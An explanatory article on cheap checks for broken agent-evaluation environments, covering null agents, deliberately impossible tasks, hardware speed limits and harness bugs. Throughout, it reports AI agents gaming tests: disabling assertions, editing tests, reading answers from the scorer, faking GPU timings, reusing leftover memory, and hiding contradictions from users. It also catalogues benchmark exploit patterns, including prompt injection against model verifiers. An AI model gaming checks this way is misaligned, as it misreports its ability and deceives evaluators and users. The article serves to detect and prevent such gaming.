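# Cheap anomaly checks that catch broken environments in agent evaluations

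## What can go wrong between an agent's work and its score?

An agent evaluation gives an AI agent a task in a software environment and scores the result automatically. The agent is a language model that works over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a command line) or a browser. Its environment is whatever it can reach while it works, including files, programs, websites and the network. A harness runs the agent, passes its tool calls to the environment and collects the result. A verifier, usually a program and sometimes a second model, then marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

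Terminology varies between sources. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for run, "grader" for verifier and "transcript" for trajectory. It also distinguishes the agent harness, or scaffold, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks and adds up the grades. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule) often include both, so people usually use "harness" for either one.

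Most readers see only the final percentage. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that such percentages shape decisions about releases, funding and deployment, although each run contributes only a pass or fail.

### One coding task, from start to score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from resolved bug reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 but later stopped reporting scores on it, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A user had complained that it ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The agent gets the text of that complaint and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests.

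Someone first has to build the environment, a container (a sealed-off software system) with the old code and the right versions of everything the code depends on. The tests come from the developers' own fix. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a large collection of similar tasks and how its builders validate them. They run the project's full test suite without the fix, then with it, and keep the task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing. They rerun each task three times and drop any whose results change. These checks remove unstable tests and containers in which nothing works, but they can't detect an answer left in the environment, such as the later fix in the version history (the git log). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, discovered that agents had found the answer to one hacking puzzle in a configuration file.

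The harness then sends the complaint to the model, runs the commands the model returns, sends back the output, and repeats this until the model submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) or hits a limit. Much of this depends on infrastructure unrelated to the model's skill. Tools may be missing, memory may run out, and files from an earlier run may still be there. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history of previous trials. The connection to the model can also fail. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI used a science quiz to compare companies that host the same open models, and encountered rate limits, empty replies and replies that broke off early. Epoch AI counted errors as failures in that experiment, which it does not do for its published results, and some hosts' scores fell substantially.

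The verifier then checks the agent's work. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the official SWE-bench service applies the agent's patch and the developers' tests to the old code, then runs the tests. The tests that failed before must now pass, and the ones that passed before must still pass. Any other result counts as a failure, whether the agent fixed half the bug, broke something else or submitted nothing usable.

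The pyreverse task breaks here because its tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers' fix introduced but the complaint never mentions. An agent that repairs the diagrams but gives its function another name fails with an import error. A before-and-after check with the developers' fix would not have caught this, because that fix contains the function.

Last, someone divides passes by tasks and publishes the rate. The denominator may not include every task. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. More seriously, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a public leaderboard on which many runs never reached the verifier. The benchmark was TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer and the verifier starts only once the conversation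 formally ends. One general-purpose harness often finished with a message that did not trigger that ending. Only 51% of its runs were graded, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Readers could not detect this from the published rate, because ungraded runs and failed runs were both scored as zero.

### Exploits, contamination and harness bugs

An exploit is a way of getting credit without doing the intended work. Much of the literature uses the terms "reward hacking" or "cheating" instead. CAISI found o4-mini doing this on SWE-bench Verified. The task was to repair code in which an assertion (a built-in sanity check) sometimes failed. The model disabled the assertion, and the tests passed.

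Contamination means the agent has access to the answer, either through training data or during the run. A harness bug is an error in the evaluation software, including the verifier and the environment, that changes scores without the agent exploiting anything. Liu's ungraded runs are an example of a harness bug.

Exploits and contamination overlap in practice. In CAISI's logs, o3 downloaded the current version of the function it had to fix. Contamination through training doesn't require the agent to look up the answer. OpenAI found that, for certain tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the reference solution (the task author's correct answer) from memory. A trajectory based on a memorised fix may look like ordinary good work, which makes this the hardest of these faults to see in a log.

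CAISI uses a narrower division. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the centre's search through its old evaluation logs in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task actually works. They divide it into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring system without fulfilling the spirit of the task. On CVE-Bench, for instance, agents must attack a server through one specific, known vulnerability. GPT-4o instead sent a server endless random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring system recorded a success because it checked only for that outcome. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and treats those figures as lower bounds.

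This scheme excludes training-data contamination, as well as harness bugs, which involve no cheating. CAISI also doesn't consider whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule. Its *Background* to the study argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether the evaluator's intent was violated. That suits anomaly checks fairly well, because they examine commands and scores, not motives.

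It still helps to know who introduced a fault. An exploit requires both a gap left by whoever built the task and a model that uses it. Models differ in how readily they use such gaps, and CAISI notes that a loophole in effect penalises models that keep to the intent of their instructions. A harness bug comes from the builder alone, so a better-behaved model won't fix it. It can also affect some harnesses more than others. On the same airline tasks, a harness written specially for the benchmark got a grade for 98% of its runs, so the missing grades made the two harnesses appear to differ in ability. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises dealing with faults in the environment first, since they confound any measurement of the agent.

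### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a run that the verifier accepts although the agent did not do the intended work, as happened with the disabled assertion. A false failure is a run that the verifier rejects although the work was correct, as happens with the pyreverse tests. Exploits and contamination raise scores, while harness bugs can raise or lower them.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two requirements. An agent should be able to succeed at a task if and only if it has the skill being tested (task validity), and the verifier should report a pass if and only if the agent succeeded (outcome validity). Shortcuts and impossible tasks break task validity, while tests that are too weak or too strict break outcome validity. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity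 and seven in outcome validity. On tau-bench, an agent that returns nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

The two errors can partly cancel out in an average score. Liu re-scored 800 saved airline runs from tau-bench's successor under revised criteria. Nearly 10% of the verdicts (77) changed, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, but no model's score moved by more than 7 points.

### What an anomaly check is

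An anomaly check uses a number or pattern computed from results or logs to select runs for inspection. One example is the share of runs that reached the verifier. Dubois and colleagues suggest several more, including error messages such as "command not found", runs that ended close to a step limit, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps. A script can compute any of these without understanding the task, so the checks take little effort to run, but for the same reason a flag is only evidence of a problem.

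A search for commands that use pip, the standard installer for Python packages, would flag honest runs along with dishonest ones. CAISI saw o3 use pip to install the newest version of the library it was repairing and then read the corrected source. But CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also reports that installing software was the most common use of the internet in its evaluations, and CAISI still allows this on its cybersecurity tasks. Even an attempt to cheat may not affect the score. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restores those files before grading.

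An anomalous score can look like cheating but come from an honest mistake by the agent. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent in a machine-learning contest that reported a perfect error of exactly 0.0 on its own validation data. Its code mistakenly stored the correct answers as text but told the scoring function to expect numbers. The function couldn't match the two, so it returned zero for any set of predictions. As a result, the search process comparing candidate solutions ranked this unremarkable one as the best.

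Checks also miss problems. Dubois and colleagues, puzzled by low scores on a set of hacking tasks, searched the logs for "sorry", "dangerous" and "not able" to find refusals. They found a few, but when they read further, they saw that models refused in varied language and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

### What checking costs

Counting and text search cost almost nothing once the logs exist. Liu audited two leaderboards over a few days without running an agent or calling a model. Checks that need extra runs cost more, but the amount varies enormously. A null agent, a program that does nothing or returns a fixed answer, uses only the verifier's computing time, while repeating an evaluation with a leading model costs about as much as the original.

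An LLM judge is a language model used to check a trajectory for exploits. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models each receive a rubric, the trajectory and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence in any detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the detections with an average rating of 5 or more. Kirgis and colleagues argue that using a judge is cheaper than running more evaluations, because a judge processes the full record only a few times while an agent processes its context at every step. Whether judges or extra runs rank as cheaper therefore depends on which runs are being compared.

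Expert review is the most expensive kind of check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, and the institute says many of its transcripts run to the equivalent of dozens of pages. OpenAI's audit of just 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks took at least six experienced software engineers per task. There is a case for running cheap checks early as well as often, because *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) uncovered a major bug in a TAU-bench harness only after paying for a costly set of evaluations.

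### Two error rates

A check's true-positive rate is the share of exploits it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest runs it flags. Suppose 1,000 successful runs include 20 exploits, and a check flags every run with fewer than five steps.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The check flags 16 of the 20 runs with exploits, a true-positive rate of 80%, and 49 of the 980 runs without them, a false-positive rate of 5%. Even with these rates, only 16 of the 65 flagged runs are exploits, about one in four, so it would be badly wrong to publish the result as "65 cases of cheating". Reading the 65 flagged trajectories would still find most of the exploits, with a small fraction of the work of reading all 1,000.

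A flag is more likely to be correct when exploits are more common. If 200 of the 1,000 runs were exploits and the two rates stayed the same, the check would flag 160 exploits and 40 honest runs, so 80% of its flags would be correct. An evaluator rarely knows the true number of exploits beforehand, and anyone who reads only the flagged runs will miss the four unflagged exploits in the table. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend also reading a sample of the unflagged runs.

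## Which runs must score zero, and do they?

Evaluators know the right score for some runs in advance. A null agent does no work, so it should fail. An agent that follows its instructions should also fail a task whose tests contradict them. If either run passes, something is wrong, and evaluators can find that out without using a strong model or judging the quality of an agent's work.

### The do-nothing agent on tau-bench

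In tau-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found such requests in 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

After the conversation, the verifier compares the database with the state it should be in, which for a forbidden request is the original state. It checks nothing else, so it passes an agent that never replies as well as one that looks up the ticket, reads the rules and refuses. This is how the do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

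A null agent with a fixed reply exposes other faults. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the verifier searches the agent's reply for text from the database. An agent that replies with the entire database passes these too, which brings its total to 40%. In WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and a language model acting as the verifier accepted an empty reply to those.

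### What 19 free passes do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and a null agent passes 19 of them, or 38%. A tested agent passes 30, so its published score is 60%. Its score on the 31 tasks that the null agent failed depends on how many of its 30 passes came from the other 19.

| Passes among the 19 tasks | Passes among the other 31 | Score on those 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11 | 35% |
| 10 | 20 | 65% |
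| 0 | 30 | 97% |

The published score is compatible with anything from 11 to 30 passes on the tasks that require action. The top of that range is unlikely, since the agent would have to fail all 19 tasks that an idle program passes. The GPT-4o agent scored 35%, below the null agent's 38%, so its score alone doesn't show that it passed any task requiring action.

Anyone with the result for each task can correct for this by reporting scores separately for the tasks the null agent passes and the tasks it fails. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong, because an overeager agent that changes non-refundable tickets fails tasks that the null agent passes, and an agent that refuses for the right reason deserves its pass.

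### What the checklist recommends

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up from their audit, addresses the cause. The expected final state should be too complex for trivial changes to produce, and the expected text should be hard to guess. The verifier should not pass an agent that lists every possible answer. When builders can't remove a flaw, they should publish evidence of how much it affects scores and compare agents with suitable baselines. For tau-bench, one repair consistent with the checklist would be to require some sign that the agent had looked up the booking or explained the refusal.

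The checklist also recommends inspecting odd results from pilot runs. If agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, for example, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found one this way in CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on web applications. In one type of task, the agent must make an application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed consistently in pilot runs because they could reach the server directly over the internal network, without attacking the application. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

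Another CVE-Bench check looked for a specific delay command in the database's log. The command could appear there without the database having executed it, and this error inflated results by 32.5%. A null agent would not have exposed either fault, because both appeared only when the agent did something.

### Programs that cheat on purpose

A null agent mainly exposes verifiers that pass a run by default. On SWE-bench Verified, it submits no patch and fails, as it should. That result is little evidence of how the benchmark would score an agent that submits a patch designed to interfere with the tests.

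*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an auditing system built at the University of California, Berkeley, to look for faults of that kind. BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code, to work out how a benchmark runs and scores tasks, search for known kinds of flaw, and then write and test an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during an evaluation. Writing the exploit requires a capable model, but the finished exploit can be rerun after every change to the benchmark.

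The Berkeley group had published an earlier audit in April 2026. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, summarise it as seven attack patterns with nearly 100% success across eight benchmarks. BenchJack covered ten:

- SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierSWE, for software engineering
- MLE-bench, for machine learning
- SkillsBench, for coding skills
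- Terminal-Bench, for work in a command line
- OSWorld, for desktop computing
- WebArena, for websites
- NetArena, for computer networks
- AgentBench, for a mixture of tasks

Its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, where they scored below 90% because its tasks differ too much for one exploit to cover them all.

Wang and colleagues counted 219 distinct flaws and sorted them into eight patterns:

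| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment, so the agent can change what the verifier relies on | SWE-bench Verified |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers in a file or online | NetArena |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs text from the agent as code | AgentBench |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions that sway a model acting as verifier | WebArena |
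| Weak string matching | The verifier accepts a reply that contains the right answer among many wrong ones | WebArena |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The verifier skips a check, or does not count an error as a failure | MLE-bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | The verifier takes the result from a file or log that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task does not require, such as administrator rights | AgentBench |

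Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the count of 219 is a poor guide to how much scores could change. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output enabled the most benchmark-wide exploits, because an agent can use them without knowing the individual task. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws worse.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight patterns into a list of 30 questions for benchmark builders. Under one item, builders run a null agent, which gives empty responses, on every task and treat any score above zero as a gap in the evaluation logic. By that rule, every tau-bench task with a forbidden request needs attention, even though refusing is the right response.

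### Repairs that hold and repairs that don't

After one round of repairs by a second coding agent, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits stopped working. But when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again on the repaired benchmarks, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. If the agent's code and the verifier run in the same process, blocking one kind of interference leaves many others possible, so the builders have to separate the two.

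The four benchmarks that did better were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Over three rounds of attack and repair, their share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits in those two, but a better attacker still might.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues gave three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) the descriptions of 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told them to pass each task without solving it. The models couldn't see the verifier's code, but they found exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%.

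A model told to cheat may still solve the task legitimately, so a pass in such a run isn't always false. An LLM judge therefore read all 4,848 passing trajectories and classified 75% as exploits. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no mistakes. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed by faking the software package, the running process or the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking only one of these methods would have left the task exploitable.

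The 16% figure is uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), reports the same number of exploit trajectories (3,632) but counts 409 of 1,860 tasks as exploitable, or 22%. The whole increase comes from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, it rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Anyone quoting a rate for that benchmark should give both figures.

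### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues repair verifiers automatically with three model-driven agents, in what they call a hacker-fixer loop. The hacker, which can see the verifier's code, looks for an exploit. The fixer changes the verifier to block that exploit. A solver then attempts the task without exploits, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

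KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors, gave the clearest result. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry out known exploits from public reports, and its success rate fell from 62% to 0%. Without hints, its success rate fell from 76% to 0% and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%, although the loop had used only the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. All these tests used one task, but every KernelBench task at that level uses the same verifier.

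The final KernelBench verifier rejected every honest attempt as well as every attack. To save money, the researchers had replaced the solver with the reference solution, which never uses the standard way of loading custom graphics code. The check therefore still passed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. After the researchers had a model relax two of the defences, honest attempts passed 98% of the time for Gemini and 92% for Opus, while attacks stayed at 0%. A verifier that rejects everything still gives a null agent the correct score of zero, so evaluators need some honest runs alongside the ones that should fail.

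Terminal-Bench was harder to repair. Across 77 tasks, success with known exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and success without hints fell from 39% to 17%. Honest passes also fell, from 76% to 65%. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. As with the refusals on tau-bench, a stricter comparison of final states can't distinguish the two.

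Zeng and colleagues lost fewer honest passes. They moved the verifier into its own sandbox, copied over only the files the task should produce, and then ran the loop, replaying known honest solutions after each repair. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of unhinted attacks by Claude Opus 5 fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while its honest pass rate fell from 93.1% to 91.2%.

The new verifiers were much weaker against attackers who could read their code. On KernelBench, these attackers succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts, depending on the model, while attackers without access to the code almost never did. This matters for any benchmark with public verifier code, since an agent may have seen the code in training or be able to download it.

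### What a benchmark permits and what agents did

The attackers in these studies either were told to cheat or were programs written to do so. Their results show how a benchmark can be exploited, but not whether any model with a published score used the same methods. For example, an exploit that gets a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified is no evidence that the scores on its leaderboard are false.

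The share of tasks that can be exploited can differ greatly from the share of passing patches that are wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured both on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Attacks succeeded on 9 of its 112 tasks, about 8%. A model reviewer judged 12 of 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard to be wrong, about 0.9%. The 0.9% is not a rate of cheating, because an agent can write a wrong patch in good faith that still passes weak tests.

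The share of exploitable tasks also depends on the attacker. On the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with the same tests, Rajan found that Claude Sonnet 4 could get a deviating patch past the tests on 22.4% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both figures are far below BenchJack's near-perfect result because these models wrote patches to suit the tests, while BenchJack took over the test process itself.

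Rajan counts a patch as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution on some input. This definition is broad, since with Sonnet 5.5 only 21.8% of tasks had a difference on an input that the bug report described. But without the comparison, correct fixes would also count as exploits. When the attacker couldn't see part of the reference solution, 28 of its 91 "exploits" that passed the tests were the correct fix.

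### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests what agents do without being told to cheat. It alters the tests in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, so that they contradict the task's instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result. For example, if a function should return 2 for a certain input, the altered test passes only if it returns 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The prompt tells agents to follow the written specification, to stop and report any faulty test, and not to modify the tests, so an agent that passes has broken its instructions.

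This works only if the altered task is impossible. A model wrote the alterations, so the researchers checked each SWE-bench task with two runs that should fail, one with the original correct patch and one with an empty patch, which is effectively a null agent. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of these runs passed, which left 349 tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so its 103 altered tasks didn't get this check.

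On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the tested input, counted how often the test had called it, or produced values that counted as equal to anything. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed only three tasks (2.9%). These passes may not be cheating, since there were so few and nobody checked the alterations.

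The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often agents cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tried four versions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests, which was impossible. With that prompt, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. With the strictest, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under a strict prompt. Letting it flag the task for a human and quit lowered that to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

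### Newer models on impossible tasks

For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks on the same principle. Each has five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

The researchers' prompt told agents to follow the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added one sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 total attempts. Much of the original cheating rate probably reflects how models resolve an ambiguous request. The ambiguity doesn't fully excuse the three models that cheated, which recognised the contradiction in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly told the user about it only 27% of the time.

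Anthropic's models also differ on the company's own impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them with no special prompt and 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These rates aren't comparable with the others because the tasks and prompts differ.

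Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models in their study cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no clear trend with capability in an evaluation where cheating included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task. It attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. An evaluator can't infer a model's behaviour from its general ability, so they have to run the check on each new model, with the prompt and harness used in the real evaluation.

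A benchmark needs only a few tasks altered so that they can't be passed honestly. If an agent passes one, its trajectories on the ordinary tasks are worth reading closely. The pass rate on altered tasks doesn't estimate how often the agent cheats on ordinary ones, because it may behave differently when it can pass honestly.

Impossible tasks also fail to catch an agent that copies the reference solution from the version history or remembers it from training. The reference solution fails the altered test, so the agent does too. On the ordinary version, the agent passes and looks highly capable.

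## When is a score too high to believe?

A null agent should score zero, but nobody knows in advance what a working agent should score. The firmest comparison for a working agent's result is a physical limit, since a program can't finish sooner than the hardware can do its arithmetic. Evaluators can also compare the result with the best human result, the same model's results on similar tasks, or an earlier model's results on the same tasks.

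If a program appears to beat a physical limit, either the measurement or the calculated limit is wrong. Beating any of the other three does not by itself prove an error, because the new model may be better. The human result can also be wrong. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, pays people to attempt its tasks for comparison. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that participants occasionally failed to start their clock on time.

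### The limit set by the hardware

KernelBench measures how fast an agent's kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor, or GPU) run compared with a standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, shows how to calculate the fastest possible time for one task, multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100 GPU.

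Each entry in the result takes 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole job takes 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion. At its peak rate of 990 trillion operations per second, the H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. It also has to read both matrices and write the result, about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can compute and move data at the same time, so the limit is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. This assumes perfect use of the hardware, which real kernels rarely achieve, so even a result very close to the limit should be checked.

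Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built such limits into the scoring of 235 kernel tasks at Nvidia. The score depends on three running times, those of the agent's kernel, a baseline kernel and the theoretical limit:

score = (baseline − limit) / ((kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit))

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A kernel measured at 25 microseconds would score 2, above the scale's maximum of 1. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason to audit both the kernel and the limit.

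They audit the limit because their software calculates it from the size of the inputs and ignores the values. If a matrix is mostly zeros, a kernel can skip most of the arithmetic and legitimately finish early.

The limit also can't catch exploits that are fast but not impossibly fast. Some kernels in the Nvidia tests ran ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still took more than ten times as long as the limit. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for exploits. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was calculating at lower numerical precision than the task required. Such a kernel still does real work, but less of it, so its time can look ordinary. The team caught these exploits with runtime checks and an LLM judge that read the code.

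### How a kernel can seem to take no time

A CPU sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish. The GPU keeps this work in queues called streams, and a timer is accurate only if it waits for the stream running the work. KernelBench's developers saw kernels run on one stream while the evaluation timed another, so the measured times were far too short. In the Nvidia tests, 100 submissions hid work on other streams, and another 134 replaced functions such as the one that reports elapsed time.

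A separate flaw in KernelBench let a kernel pass without computing anything. The evaluation ran the reference solution first, and the answer stayed in GPU memory after the program released that memory. A kernel that then requested new memory could receive the same block, with the answer still in it, and return it unchanged. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* traces this to `torch.empty()`, a PyTorch function that reserves memory without clearing it. A null agent that returned an uncleared block of the right size could have caught the flaw, but one that returned nothing would have missed it.

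Wafer, a company that develops GPU kernels with AI, added a check for a related fault, in which a kernel read past the end of its memory and its result depended on whatever was there. The check compares the results of repeated runs bit for bit. It would probably not catch a kernel that returns an old answer left in memory, because that answer could be the same each time. Lin and colleagues guard against reused answers by testing with several random inputs and by moving the data to new memory addresses before each timed run.

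KernelBench also had a timing fault that required no exploit. Dozens of its tasks finished in microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could exceed the time spent on the work itself and hide the difference between an excellent kernel and a naive one. The developers enlarged the tasks so that most would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The time for one simple operation, ReLU, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

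KernelBench now includes a set of kernels that cheat on purpose, and its tests confirm that the evaluation either rejects them or flags their speed-up as excessive, which by default means more than ten times as fast as the reference. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe similar cheating in live GPU competitions in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. The evaluation code was public, and exploits ranged from manipulated timers to physically impossible scores.

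### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrites PyTorch operations as kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

Outsiders tried the code within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user on X measured a threefold slowdown, and that OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer found a subtle error in the original code. Sakana then said in a statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to Techmeme, chief executive David Ha told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level".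 A 100% gain means twice the speed, so the top of the claimed range had fallen from 100 times to 2 times.

The company's researchers returned to the subject in September with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their new system got an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, far better than the published results of Kevin-32B, a model trained specifically to write kernels. This time the jump prompted them to investigate before publication, and they found that the difference came largely from flawed tasks. Without those tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times, which is within Ha's range, although it comes from a later system.

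Sakana had also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels from the original project. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it for a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel listed as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, until they accepted one or ran out. This focuses the review on the kernels where a false result would do the most damage, since people usually quote the fastest one.

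### METR's inspection of o3

METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, using two sets of tasks. RE-Bench covers AI research and engineering, and many of its tasks measure how much an agent can improve something, such as a program's running time. HCAST is a larger collection of software tasks, many of which are graded pass or fail, and none gives a score above 1.

METR's researchers read the RE-Bench runs with anomalously high scores and found exploits in three groups of tasks. They then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more exploits than they had by checking only high scores, because many attempts to cheat had failed. o3 tried to cheat in 30.4% of its RE-Bench runs. METR left out one task that forbids certain PyTorch operations, because models often used them anyway and METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

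One task was to write a fast kernel. o3's program searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it instead of computing the result. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU, so its solution appeared to run almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 had to speed up a training script without changing the resulting model, and it eventually cheated in every run.

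METR also tested whether instructions would reduce cheating on this training task. With the original prompt, o3 described a plan to cheat in its first response in 80% of 20 attempts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results for two other prompts. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when it said not to reward hack. With 20 attempts per prompt, these differences are too small to rank the prompts, but none of the prompts made a high score trustworthy. On the kernel task, o3 seemed to understand what the user wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

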